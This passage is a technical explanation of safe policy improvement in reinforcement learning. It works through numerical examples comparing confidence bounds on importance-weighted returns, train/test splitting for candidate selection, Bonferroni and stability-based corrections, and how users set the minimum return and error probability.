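The methods are easiest to compare when all weights equal 1, which happens when the tested policy produced the data. Suppose 400 returns have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and δ is 0.05. No return can exceed 1, so c = 1 is a natural threshold that we can choose without data.

In the clipped bound, ln(2/δ) is 3.689. The middle term is 7 × 3.689 / (3 × 399) = 0.022 and the last term is 0.20 × √(2 × 3.689/400) = 0.027, so the bound is about 0.651. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the standard deviation and subtracts 0.061, which gives 0.639. The t-test subtracts 1.65 × 0.20/20 = 0.016 and gives 0.684.

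With J_min = 0.66, the algorithm would return this policy if it used the t-test, but would report No Solution Found (NSF) if it used either of the other two methods on the same data. A user who sees only NSF cannot tell whether it resulted from a weak policy or a conservative bound.

The t-test can give a lower bound that is too high far more often than the user allowed. Suppose that a treatment saves 99% of patients, that a return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and that the record contains 100 patients. The true expected return is 0.99. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, every patient in the record survived. The standard deviation is then zero, and the t-test gives a "95% lower bound" of 1.00. Its error rate is therefore about 37%, though the user allowed 5%. The bootstrap gives the same bound when every patient survived, because every resample contains only ones. The clipped bound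 for such a record is 0.913.

### The gamma simulation

Thomas and colleagues measured error rates on artificial data from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They drew a sample, computed a 95% lower bound with each method, and counted an error if the bound exceeded 100. In the paper on policy improvement, they did this 100,000 times for each sample size between 20 and 2,000. The clipped bound was never too high. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as they grew. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% at every size.

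The dissertation repeats the experiment with a million trials and with samples as small as five. The clipped bound again made no errors, and the t-test behaved as before. But BCa's error rate was now above 5%, though close to it for most sample sizes. The difference is small and mainly affects how to describe BCa, whose error rate is approximately δ but can exceed it.

A long upper tail makes the t-test conservative. Most small samples contain too few of the rare large values, so their mean is too low and the lower bound is lower than it needs to be. The data from the surviving patients are skewed the other way, with a rare value far below the others. Weighted returns usually look more like the gamma data, but their upper tail can be much longer. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is 1.4 for this gamma distribution and about 10 for the ten-visit weights. The simulation therefore provides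 little evidence about how BCa behaves when a few trajectories have most of the weight.

### Betting against a mean

In 2015, users had to choose between an exact bound with a wide margin and a tighter bound that might be wrong. More recent exact bounds have removed much of this tradeoff.

One family of lower bounds on the mean uses an imaginary bet. To test whether the mean could be as low as m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before seeing each value X, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/m. The value then multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(X − m). If the true mean is m or less, the money does not grow on average. It never becomes negative, because X is at least 0 and λ is at most 1/m. By Markov's inequality, if the true mean is m or less, the gambler ends with 1/δ units or more with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a gambler who ends with at least 20 units can reject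 m. The lower bound is the smallest m that the data do not reject.

Suppose half of the 400 returns were 0.5 and the other half 0.9, giving the mean of 0.70 and standard deviation of 0.20. With m = 0.66 and a stake fixed at 1, each return of 0.5 multiplies the gambler's money by 0.84, and each 0.9 multiplies it by 1.24. After all 400 returns, the gambler has about 3,500 units, far more than the 20 needed. The lower bound is 0.673, so the policy passes at J_min = 0.66 under an exact method, although it failed under the clipped bound.

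The argument doesn't require an upper limit on X, so it suits weighted returns well. In the ten-visit example, where the true value is 0.70, a stake of 0.1 gives a lower bound of about 0.5, compared with 0.34 for the clipped bound and 0.53 for the t-test. The values also don't have to be independent or identically distributed, as long as each has the right expectation given the earlier ones, so the records can come from several behaviour policies.

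*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used betting to evaluate new policies from old data, for problems with one decision per person. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) developed the approach further, and one of its versions works without knowing the largest possible weight. These bounds hold at all sample sizes at once, so an analyst can check them after each new person without raising the error probability. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses such bounds, with truncated weights, to identify the best of several policies.

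An algorithm that receives one fixed record does not need this extra protection and can use a narrower bound. The gambler can choose each stake based on earlier values, but never on the next one. *STaR-Bets* (2025) uses stakes designed for a sample size known in advance. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, let the stake depend on how close the gambler is to the target, how many values remain and how variable the values have been. They prove that, for independent values between 0 and 1 from one distribution, their interval becomes as narrow as the usual normal one in large samples, while its error probability stays below δ in samples of any size. For every distribution they tried, it was narrower than the *STaR-Bets* interval once the sample was large enough.

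### Random weights and logarithms

An older method, which Gaffke proposed in 2005, does as well in many cases. It adds a single zero to the data and averages all n+1 values using random positive weights that sum to 1, with every such combination equally likely. After many repetitions, the lower bound is the value that a share δ of the averages fall below. The method resembles a bootstrap, and the added zero represents bad outcomes that the sample might have missed. It remained a conjecture that the error probability stays below δ until Vlassis and a co-author published a proof in 2026.

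Gaffke already knew that the test is never weaker than one based on a bet with the best constant stake chosen in hindsight. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, proved that the interval also becomes as narrow as the normal one in large samples, and it was the shortest in all their simulations. It isn't the best possible, since they construct a test that is sometimes stronger and never weaker, but this does not yet yield a generally shorter interval. Applied to the two small data sets above, the methods give these 95% lower bounds:

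| Method | 400 returns, half 0.5 and half 0.9 | 100 patients, all survived (true value 0.99) | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.64 | 0.88 | yes |
| Clipped bound, c = 1 | 0.65 | 0.91 | yes |
| Betting, stake fixed at 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 | yes |
| Gaffke | 0.68 | 0.97 | yes |
| t-test | 0.68 | 1.00 | no |

On the 400 returns, Gaffke's bound is almost as tight as the t-test's, and on the patients it does not exceed the true value. Its weakness is that it requires independent values, which betting does not. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) adds that when the values have different means, the bound applies to the largest mean, not the average of the means. This is harmless for importance sampling, because a behaviour policy that never takes some action can only push the mean of its weighted returns below J(π_new), so the largest mean is still no higher than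 J(π_new).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2024 method that smooths large weights with a logarithm instead of applying a hard threshold. It replaces a weighted reward X with ln(1 + λX)/λ, for some small positive λ. This hardly changes small values but shrinks large ones. With λ = 0.1, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.68 and 40 becomes 16. As with clipping, the result is never above the original, so the estimate tends to be too low. The method's guarantee covers choosing among policies as well as evaluating one.

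### Adding synthetic trajectories

All these bounds get worse when few recorded trajectories resemble what the new policy would do. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, try to make up for the missing data with synthetic trajectories from a generative model trained on the record. Such a model can be wrong, so treating its output as real data is dangerous. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, importance sampling on a mix of real and synthetic trajectories gave intervals about 0.008 wide that missed the true value, while real data alone gave an interval about 1.5 wide that contained it.

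DR-PPI, a method for estimating a policy's overall expected return, uses the real data to correct the model. It trains the model on half of the record and simulates the new policy to get a first estimate. For each trajectory in the other half, it calculates the real weighted return minus the average simulated return from the same starting situation. It adds the average of these differences, which estimates the model's error, to the first estimate. It then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure, averages the two results and puts a confidence interval based on a normal approximation around that average. The correction removes the model's bias even if the model is bad. A good model also narrows the interval, because the differences vary less than the weighted returns themselves.

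The gain from DR-PPI depended on the problem. For sepsis, its interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for the bootstrap on real data. For a simulated robot and for hospital records of potassium treatment, the bootstrap interval was slightly narrower. DR-PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, but each problem had only 25 to 50 repetitions, too few to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8%.

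DR-PPI's guarantee is approximate because it holds only in the limit of infinitely many real and synthetic trajectories. Mandyam and colleagues also cap the largest weights in some cases, but their theory doesn't account for the resulting bias. When returns are non-negative, capping the weights would not by itself invalidate a lower bound, but DR-PPI's intervals also have an upper bound, which a cap can push below the true expected return.

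A companion method, CP-Gen, is for patients who all start in the same condition. It builds a band meant to contain 95% of the differences between real and simulated returns, and its guarantee allows for an additional error that shrinks with more data. In the same experiments, its intervals contained the true value 92% to 98% of the time. However, a band that contains most of the individual differences may not contain their average, which matters when bounding an expected return. For example, if 96% of the differences are 0 and 4% are 100, a band from 0 to 0 contains more than 95% of them, but their average is 4.

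For practical use, Mandyam and colleagues recommend computing both the bootstrap and DR-PPI intervals and keeping the narrower one, and they leave a rigorous rule for later work. Choosing after seeing both intervals has the same flaw as choosing c on the test data. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the narrower one could miss it up to 10% of the time. To keep the error probability at δ, a user has to choose the method before seeing the results or compute each interval with an error probability of δ/2.

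## How does the algorithm choose the one policy that it tests?

The lower bounds described above hold for a policy chosen without using the data from which the bounds are computed. If an algorithm also uses that data to search for a policy, the bounds are no longer valid. The 2015 algorithm therefore divides the record in two, and uses one part to select a single policy and the other to test it.

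### Searching and testing on the same data

Suppose an algorithm considers two policies, both bad, and tests each on the whole record with δ = 0.05. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing because its lower bound is too high, and the algorithm makes an error if either passes. As Thomas and colleagues point out, the error probability can therefore be as large as 2δ, or 10%. If each policy has exactly a 5% chance of passing, the error probability is 10% when the two never pass on the same record and 9.75% when the tests are independent. With a hundred such policies and independent tests, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

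Tests on the same record are rarely independent. Two nearly identical policies have nearly identical weighted returns, so they usually pass or fail together, and testing both adds little error. But a useful search covers very different policies, often infinitely many.

Testing only one policy doesn't make the guarantee valid if the algorithm used the same data to choose that policy. Suppose that 100 policies all have an expected return of 0.65, J_min is 0.655, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. If the estimates are independent, the highest is about 0.675 on average, because choosing the highest estimate favors policies whose returns were overestimated. A t-test on the same data subtracts about 0.016 and gives a "95% lower bound" of about 0.659, which is above J_min. The algorithm would return a bad policy in about 80% of uses.

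### One fifth to choose, four fifths to test

The 2015 algorithm has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for one policy, the *candidate policy*.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least J_min. Otherwise return NSF.

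Steps 3 and 4 are the *safety test*. With 500 trajectories, the algorithm uses 100 to search for a candidate policy and 400 to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm does not test the runner-up, because a second test on the same 400 trajectories could raise the error probability to 2δ.

The proof that the error probability is at most δ takes three lines:

1. For any given training set, the candidate π_c is one fixed policy, and the test set is new data that had no influence on it.
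2. If J(π_c) ≥ J_min, returning π_c is not an error. If J(π_c) < J_min, the algorithm returns π_c only when the lower bound is at least J_min and therefore above J(π_c), which happens with probability at most δ.
3. Since the error probability is at most δ for every possible training set, it is also at most δ on average over all of them.

The proof does not depend on how the search works. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial on algorithms that keep to a user's constraints with a chosen probability, makes the same point about its own two-part design. The candidate could come from a standard reinforcement learning method, from a badly wrong model of the patients or from a doctor's guess. A poor search makes NSF more likely but cannot push the error probability above δ. (With a t-test or bootstrap, line 2 holds only approximately, and so does the result.)

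The proof requires that the test data have no influence on the candidate policy, and it is easy to break this rule by accident. For example, an analyst might use all the data to decide which facts about a visitor the policy should consider, and split the data only afterwards. Cho and colleagues avoided this mistake in their study of text messages. Most of their roughly 1.2 million observations had gone into constructing the set of possible policies, so they used only the remaining 13,000 or so to select and test a policy.

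### Predicting the result of the safety test

The obvious candidate is the policy with the highest estimated return. Such a policy often differs a lot from the behaviour policy, which makes its weighted returns vary widely and its lower bound low. It would then fail the safety test even if it were very good. The 2015 algorithm instead gives each policy the score

$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} \hat J(\pi) & \text{if } \hat L(\pi) \ge J_{\min} \\ \hat L(\pi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

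and selects the policy with the highest score. Here Ĵ(π) is the policy's estimated return and L̂(π) is a prediction of the lower bound that the safety test will compute. The prediction takes the mean and standard deviation of the weighted returns from the training set, but it uses the number of trajectories in the test set. The algorithm may know how large the test set is, as long as it doesn't look at what the set contains.

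Suppose there are 100 training and 400 test trajectories, the safety test is a t-test, δ is 0.05 and J_min is 0.66. The search compares three policies:

| Policy | Estimated return | Standard deviation of weighted returns | Predicted lower bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Policy A has the highest estimated return, but the algorithm predicts that it will fail. The algorithm predicts that B and C will both pass, so it selects B, which has the higher estimated return of the two. If the prediction had used the 100 training trajectories as the sample size, B's predicted bound would have been 0.64, and the algorithm would have chosen C.

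Thomas and colleagues compute Ĵ with weighted importance sampling. (For simplicity, the table uses a single estimate for both purposes.) The bias of weighted importance sampling is tolerable here because Ĵ only ranks policies and is not used in the safety test.

If no policy is predicted to pass, the algorithm tests the one with the highest predicted bound. It searches for policies using CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that tries many settings of a policy's parameters and moves towards those with higher scores. Scoring failing policies by their predicted bound helps this search, because if they all had the same score, the optimiser could not favour those closest to passing.

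The code in *Candidate Selection*, part of UMass Amherst's tutorial, uses a slightly different score. A solution that is predicted to fail gets −100,000, minus the amount by which it is predicted to break each constraint. Any solution that is predicted to pass therefore ranks above all those predicted to fail, and among the latter, solutions that are closer to passing rank higher.

A policy that is predicted to pass may still have a substantial chance of failing. If the estimates in the table are exactly right, B has only about a 77% chance of passing the safety test, because the average of 400 new returns will differ from 0.72. C has about a 99% chance. The score doesn't account for this difference, so the algorithm chooses B, which has an expected return 0.02 higher but a much higher risk of NSF.

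To correct for overconfident predictions, the UMass Amherst tutorial doubles the margin when it predicts the test result, but not in the test itself. In the example, this lowers B's predicted bound to 0.64 and C's to 0.67, so the algorithm selects C. The tutorial calls the doubling a "hack", but the proof still holds because the doubling affects only the choice of candidate. Other researchers have looked for a more principled balance, including Bastani and colleagues, who describe two methods from 2025 that work out the trade-off between how close a policy comes to the best possible one and how likely it is to outperform the existing policy.

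### Overfitting and mixed policies

The larger problem is error in the training-set estimates. With 100 trajectories and a standard deviation of 0.5, an estimated return has a standard error of 0.05. If the search compares 1,000 policies that all have an expected return of 0.65, and their estimates are independent, the highest estimate will be about 0.81. The algorithm would predict that this policy will pass at J_min = 0.66. On the test set, the policy's average return would be about 0.65 and its lower bound about 0.61, so the algorithm would report NSF.

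This is *overfitting*, in which the search finds a policy that suits chance features of the training set. It doesn't endanger the guarantee, because the mistake shows up on the test set. But the algorithm uses its only test on a bad candidate, even if the search also came across a good one. Thomas and colleagues observed this mainly when there were few trajectories.

Their remedy is to keep the candidate close to an existing policy π₀. Instead of searching all policies, the algorithm searches only *mixed policies*:

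$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

In every situation, a mixed policy follows a new policy π with probability α and the existing policy π₀ with probability 1−α. If π₀ chooses an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy chooses it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever π is. A larger α allows a larger change, from none at α = 0 to any policy at α = 1.

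Mixing also reduces the variation in the importance weights. Suppose the existing policy showed each of the two groups of advertisements with probability 0.5 on each of ten visits, and the new policy always shows group A. Without mixing, a visitor who saw group A ten times has a weight of 1,024, every other visitor has a weight of 0, and the standard deviation of the weights is 32. With α = 0.5, the largest weight is 58 and the standard deviation is 2.9. With α = 0.2, the largest weight is 6.2 and the standard deviation is 0.7. A policy closer to the existing one is therefore easier to evaluate from the same data, but it can improve on the existing policy only by a limited amount.

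The right α depends on the amount of data, and the algorithm finds it by *cross-validation* within the training set. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts. For a given α, it sets one part aside, searches for the best mixed policy using the others, and computes that policy's score f on the part it set aside. It does this for each part in turn and averages the scores. An α that allows too much overfitting produces policies that score badly on the parts set aside. The algorithm picks the α with the highest average score and runs the search once more on the entire training set. None of these steps use the test set, so the proof still applies.

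Thomas and colleagues tried this on mountain car, the test problem with the underpowered car. The algorithm could produce an improved policy from 900 trajectories with the clipped bound and no mixing, and from 400 with mixing and cross-validation. Mixing and cross-validation take more computing time, since each α requires up to 20 separate searches. In experiments that collected more data over time, using cross-validation after the first improvement made the program much slower and brought little further benefit.

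Mixing limits the change equally in every situation, even where the data would support a bigger change. The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) instead limits where the policy can change, considering only changes for which the data contain many similar cases.

### What splitting the data costs

Margins shrink with the square root of the number of trajectories, so testing on four fifths of the record makes them about 12% wider than testing on all of it. Splitting affects the search more, because using only the remaining fifth makes the standard errors of its estimates 2.2 times as large as using the full record.

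A larger training set would improve the search but leave less data for the test. Cho and colleagues varied the share of data used for training in a simulation with 1,000 people, 2,500 possible policies and fairly large differences between policies. The algorithm returned a new policy in 51% of runs when it used 25% of the data to choose the candidate, in 40% when it used half, and in 21% when it used 75%. This supports using a small training set, as in the 2015 algorithm, at least for problems in which a good policy is easy to recognise.

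Splitting also makes the answer depend on chance. Two analysts with the same record, J_min and δ can get different results if they divide the trajectories differently. The risk is greatest when the differences between policies are small compared with the noise. Cho and colleagues found that a policy that looks safe in one part of the data then often doesn't look safe in the other.

### Several candidates at δ/k

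An algorithm can test k candidates instead of one if it tests each with an error probability of δ/k. The probability that at least one bad candidate passes is then at most k × δ/k = δ, even if the tests are not independent. This method is called a *Bonferroni correction*, and it relies on an inequality called the *union bound*. The algorithm must choose all k candidates before anyone looks at the test data, and it may then return any one that passes.

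Testing more candidates makes each test stricter, but not by much. With a bound based on the normal distribution and δ = 0.05, a single candidate needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors, each of five candidates needs 2.33, and each of a hundred needs 3.29. To keep the margin the same size in units of return, the algorithm needs twice as much test data for five candidates as for one, and four times as much for a hundred. Extra candidates are worthwhile if they are very different from one another and the search can't determine which is best. Near-copies of the same policy make the test stricter without adding much chance of success.

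*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy chosen from the candidates in this way is no worse than the existing policy and improves on it by at least as much as any candidate does, minus twice that candidate's margin. For example, if one candidate is better than the existing policy by 0.05 and its margin is 0.01, the chosen policy is better by at least 0.03.

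The correction can cover several requirements as well as several candidates. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) selects a rule for accepting proposed updates, appealing to a further check or abstaining. Each rule has to meet three requirements, so the error probability is divided by three times the number of rules. For n observations and k rules, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 observations, this is 0.045 for one rule and 0.057 for ten. If no rule qualifies, the method uses a rule that abstains from every proposal.

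### Policy Learning with Abstention

Sawarni and colleagues combine this correction with a different way of producing candidates. Their method handles problems with one decision per person and two options, such as treating a patient or not. It first uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value, then collects all policies whose estimated values are almost as high. If one of these policies disagrees with the first about some people, it is unclear from the data which option is better for them, so the method creates a version that abstains for those people. Finally, it uses the other half of the training data to choose among the abstaining versions.

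In this last step, the reward for abstaining is the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. With a larger bonus, the method abstains for more people. Sawarni and colleagues produce one candidate policy for each of five bonuses from 0 to 0.20. They replace every abstention with the existing policy's decision, so each candidate changes a person's treatment only when the evidence is fairly clear.

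The safety test then computes a lower bound on the difference between the candidate's value and the existing policy's value. People for whom both policies make the same decision contribute zero to this difference, so they add no noise. If a candidate changes the decision for 10% of people, the standard deviation of the difference could be about a third of what it would be if the candidate changed every decision. The method tests the five candidates at δ/5 each, starting with the smallest bonus, and returns the first one whose lower bound is above zero.

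Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using the clipped bound and the other using the t-test. The comparison also included a simpler method, "Safe EWM", which tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. In the artificial data, treatment helps half of the people and harms the other half. Sawarni and colleagues varied the noise, the quality of the existing policy and the sample size (200 to 5,000).

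The abstention method kept its mistake rate within δ and had the highest improvement rate with 1,000 samples or more, while Safe EWM did better with 500 or fewer. In the larger samples, the policies that the abstention method returned also had the largest average gain. As the noise increased, the method kept its advantage in improvement rate, and its mistake rate stayed comparable to the other methods'.

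Safe EWM uses the same kind of test with a single candidate, so the abstention method's advantage in larger samples must come from its candidates. Safe EWM's advantage in small samples is plausible because the abstention method splits its training data again and then requires each candidate to pass at an error probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

Unlike the 2015 algorithm, the method does not handle sequences of decisions or more than two options, and its guarantee is approximate because its bound relies on a normal approximation. It still splits the data. Sawarni and colleagues note that they have no efficient way to run the first stage for common types of policy such as decision trees.

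### Using all the data twice

SNPL ("safe noisy policy learning"), the method of Cho and colleagues, selects a policy and tests it on the same data. This would normally break the guarantee because the selected policy may have done well because of a few lucky observations. SNPL adds random noise to the selection so that no single observation can influence it much. The idea comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to keep published statistics from revealing facts about individuals.

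A selection procedure is *ε-stable* if replacing any one observation changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is small, the selected policy depends little on chance features of the record. A lower bound computed from the same record is then almost as reliable as one computed from new data, and the user can compensate for the difference by computing the bound with a smaller error probability.

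SNPL goes through a finite list of policies. For each one, it computes a lower bound, adds random noise and keeps the policy if the result is above a threshold that is also noisy. It stops when it has kept a set number of policies, ten in the experiments. It then computes new lower bounds for these policies, without noise but with a correction for testing ten of them. It returns the policy with the best estimated outcome among those that pass. If none passes, it returns the existing policy, which corresponds to NSF.

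The correction for reusing the data is small. Cho and colleagues allowed an error probability of 0.10 and set ε to 0.1/√n, so by their formula the final bounds must use an error probability of about 0.081. But these bounds have to cover only ten policies instead of the whole list. In the text-message study, the list had 2,949 policies and each had to meet two requirements. The main part of the exact margin is about 28% narrower than with a Bonferroni correction for the entire list.

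Cho and colleagues drew 300 random samples from the 13,000 observations to measure how often each method found an acceptable policy. An acceptable policy had to keep more people active without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. With samples of 12,000 and exact bounds, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The alternatives were data splitting with three different shares and a Bonferroni correction for the whole list, and none of them returned a new policy in more than 34% of runs. SNPL's average gain was 150% higher than that of the best alternative, and every policy it returned met the requirements.

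Data splitting was much less safe when Cho and colleagues combined approximate bounds with small samples. In the worst case, with 500 observations or fewer and 75% of them used for selection, 44% of the returned policies violated a requirement. Splitting the data prevents the search from biasing the test, but it can't correct a bound that is unreliable with the amount of data left for testing.

SNPL's advantage disappears when good policies are easy to recognise. In the simulation with 1,000 people and larger differences between policies, all methods used approximate bounds. With 2,500 policies, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction and 51% for data splitting with a quarter of the data for selection. With 500 policies, the figures were 19% for SNPL and 63% for the Bonferroni correction. No method returned an unacceptable policy. The simulation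 suggests that a user with a short list of policies and large differences between them should test the whole list.

Unlike the 2015 algorithm, SNPL also cannot search an unlimited range of policies. It needs a list that someone has drawn up beforehand, using other data or no data. In the text-message study, drawing up the list used most of the 1.2 million observations. Because SNPL stops once it has kept ten policies, it may never examine a better one further down the list.

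SNPL also does not handle sequences of decisions. The noise it must add grows with the largest possible importance weight, because one observation with a huge weight can change a lower bound considerably. With one decision and two equally likely options, the largest weight is 2, but with ten such decisions in a row it is 1,024. For long trajectories, the noise required to hide the influence of a single trajectory could easily exceed the differences between policies.

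## How should the user set the minimum return and the error probability?

The user has to supply the minimum return, J_min, and the error probability, δ, whichever method picks the candidate and computes the bound. A policy counts as bad if its expected return is below J_min, and δ limits how often the algorithm may return a bad policy. The right values depend on what the user would lose by deploying a worse policy or by keeping the old one for longer.

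### Four ways to set the minimum return

The simplest choice for the minimum return is the current policy's return. Thomas considers it appropriate when someone must be persuaded to let an algorithm adjust a previously fixed policy, because the algorithm is then unlikely to return a worse one.

A user may also set the minimum above the current policy's return, since replacing a policy takes work that the return does not measure. Or a user may set it slightly below, for instance because the new policy is cheaper to run. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a tolerated loss, the ζ described earlier, in its definition of safe policy improvement. The minimum may also be unrelated to the current policy, as when an advertising campaign has to cover its costs.

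On Thomas's simulated website, the current policy earns 0.00432 clicks per visit, and the exact 95% lower bound for the improved policy was 0.00447. The four rules then give different answers:

| Rule | J_min | Does the improved policy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy's rate | 0.00432 | yes |
| Current rate plus 5% | 0.00454 | no |
| Current rate minus 5% | 0.00411 | yes |
| Campaign breaks even at 0.0045 | 0.00450 | no |

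The improved policy's true rate is about 0.00496, so it meets all four requirements. It fails two of the tests only because there is too little data to confirm this.

Tolerated losses can compound if the user runs the algorithm repeatedly and compares with the latest policy each time. Ten updates that each lose 5% leave about 60% of the original return. Comparing with the original policy every time avoids this. Thomas also suggests raising J_min between runs to an estimate of the return of the best policy found so far.

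J_min affects the search as well as the test, because the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass. The three policies from the earlier example have estimated returns of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70 and standard deviations of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2. With J_min = 0.66, the algorithm selects the second. With J_min = 0.54, it selects the first, whose weighted returns vary so much that it has only about an even chance of passing. With J_min = 0.69, it predicts that all three will fail and selects the third, which comes closest to passing. Lowering J_min before the search can therefore produce a candidate with a higher but less certain estimated return, without making NSF less likely.

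### From clicks and steps to the 0-to-1 scale

If m is the lowest acceptable expected total in natural units, the setting is

$$J_{\min} = \frac{m - G_{\text{lb}}}{G_{\text{ub}} - G_{\text{lb}}}$$

A required gain or a tolerated loss is a difference between two totals, so the user divides it by G_ub − G_lb without subtracting G_lb first.

In mountain car, each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so returns can be scaled from between −100 and 0 to between 0 and 1. Thomas's behaviour policy takes 28 steps on average, which gives an expected return of 0.72. The better policy takes 7, which gives 0.93. A user who wants the car to arrive within 20 steps on average would set the minimum return to 0.80. Tolerating two more steps would lower the minimum by 0.02.

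On Thomas's website, clicks per visit need no conversion, because every visitor counts as making ten visits. They do need conversion when visitors make different numbers of visits. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, allowed for up to 20 visits to a bank's website, although only about 5% of visits were repeat visits. If the average visitor makes 1.05 visits and 5% of visits lead to a click, there are 0.0525 clicks per visitor, or about 0.0026 on the rescaled range. A user who entered the click rate of 0.05 as the minimum return would require an average of one click per visitor, and would receive NSF almost every time.

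With discounting, no single number of clicks corresponds to a given J_min, because later clicks add less to the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible total over 20 visits is 8.8 instead of 20, so a click on the first visit adds 0.114 to the rescaled return and a click on the tenth adds 0.044. Instead of converting from clicks, the user can apply the formula to the current policy's recorded trajectories and average the results.

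The choice of unit can also affect which policy looks best. Using data from two banks, Theocharous and colleagues found that a method that maximised immediate clicks did best when they counted clicks per visit, while reinforcement learning did best when they counted clicks per visitor.

### When the current policy's return is itself an estimate

Nobody knows the current policy's expected return exactly. If the user sets J_min to an estimate that is too high, the algorithm reports NSF more often than necessary. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm can return a policy that meets J_min but is worse than the current one.

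With 10,000 visitors, the current policy earns about 432 clicks, and chance typically moves that number by about 21, or 5%. In roughly one such record in seven, the estimated rate is 0.0041 or lower. A new policy with a rate of 0.0042 would then count as good, although it is worse than the current policy, whose true rate is 0.00432.

One remedy is for the user to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return and an upper bound on the current policy's return, each with an error probability of δ/2, and accept the candidate only if the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound. The user then accepts a candidate that is worse than the current policy only if at least one bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. To compute the upper bound, the user can subtract each of the current policy's own returns from 1, compute a lower bound on the mean of the results, and subtract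 that bound from 1.

The UMass tutorial page *Advanced Topics* describes a general version of this method, proposed by Stephen Giguere. The user types a formula containing several unknown quantities. The algorithm computes intervals that hold for all of them together, then finds the worst value the formula could take within those intervals.

The other remedy is to bound the difference directly. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, do this for recommendation systems, where each trajectory is one decision long. From data produced by a logging policy π₀, they compute for each recorded reward r

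$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{cur}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\; r$$

The mean of this quantity is J(π_new) − J(π_cur), so a lower bound on the mean is a lower bound on the improvement. For longer trajectories, the user can replace the fraction with the difference between the two policies' importance weights.

The variance of the estimated difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J_{\text{new}}) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat J_{\text{cur}}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat J_{\text{new}}, \hat J_{\text{cur}})$$

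Two similar policies have similar weighted returns on the same trajectories, so their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. The last term removes this shared error. Suppose that each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, as with 400 returns and a standard deviation of 0.20. With a t-test and δ = 0.05, the candidate's estimated return must exceed the current policy's by the following amounts:

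| Method | Required lead |
|---|---|
| Two separate bounds at δ/2 | 0.039 |
| Difference, uncorrelated estimates | 0.023 |
| Difference, correlation 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Difference, correlation 0.9 | 0.007 |

If the user knew the current policy's return exactly, the candidate would need a lead of 0.016. Bounding the difference is therefore easier than comparing the candidate with a known constant when the correlation is above 0.5.

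In simulations with 5 to 15 possible recommendations, Jeunen and Ustimenko detected real differences more often with this method than by checking whether two separate intervals overlapped. They also tested two new policies on a video platform. The first was trained to maximise a lower bound on its own value, and it raised the measure they were optimising by 0.04% to 0.27%. The second was trained to maximise a lower bound on its improvement over the existing policy, and it raised the measure by 0.14% to 0.32%. These intervals overlap, and the second test had more than twice as many users, so the results are only weak evidence that the second way of training is better.

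The clipped bound requires nonnegative values, but differences can be negative. If the current policy produced all the data, each difference is (w − 1)G, where w is the candidate's importance weight and G is the return. This is never below −1, so the user can add 1 to every value, compute the clipped bound and subtract 1 from the result.

Approximate bounds on the difference between two policies are unreliable when the policies are nearly identical. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) proves that its interval is valid only if the variance of the estimated difference does not vanish, which it does when the policies are the same. Suppose a candidate treats one person in a thousand differently and harms that person. A record of 400 people has a 67% chance of containing nobody whose treatment would change. Every difference is then zero, and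 so is the t-test's lower bound. The candidate would pass a test that requires a bound of at least zero but would fail one that requires a bound above zero.

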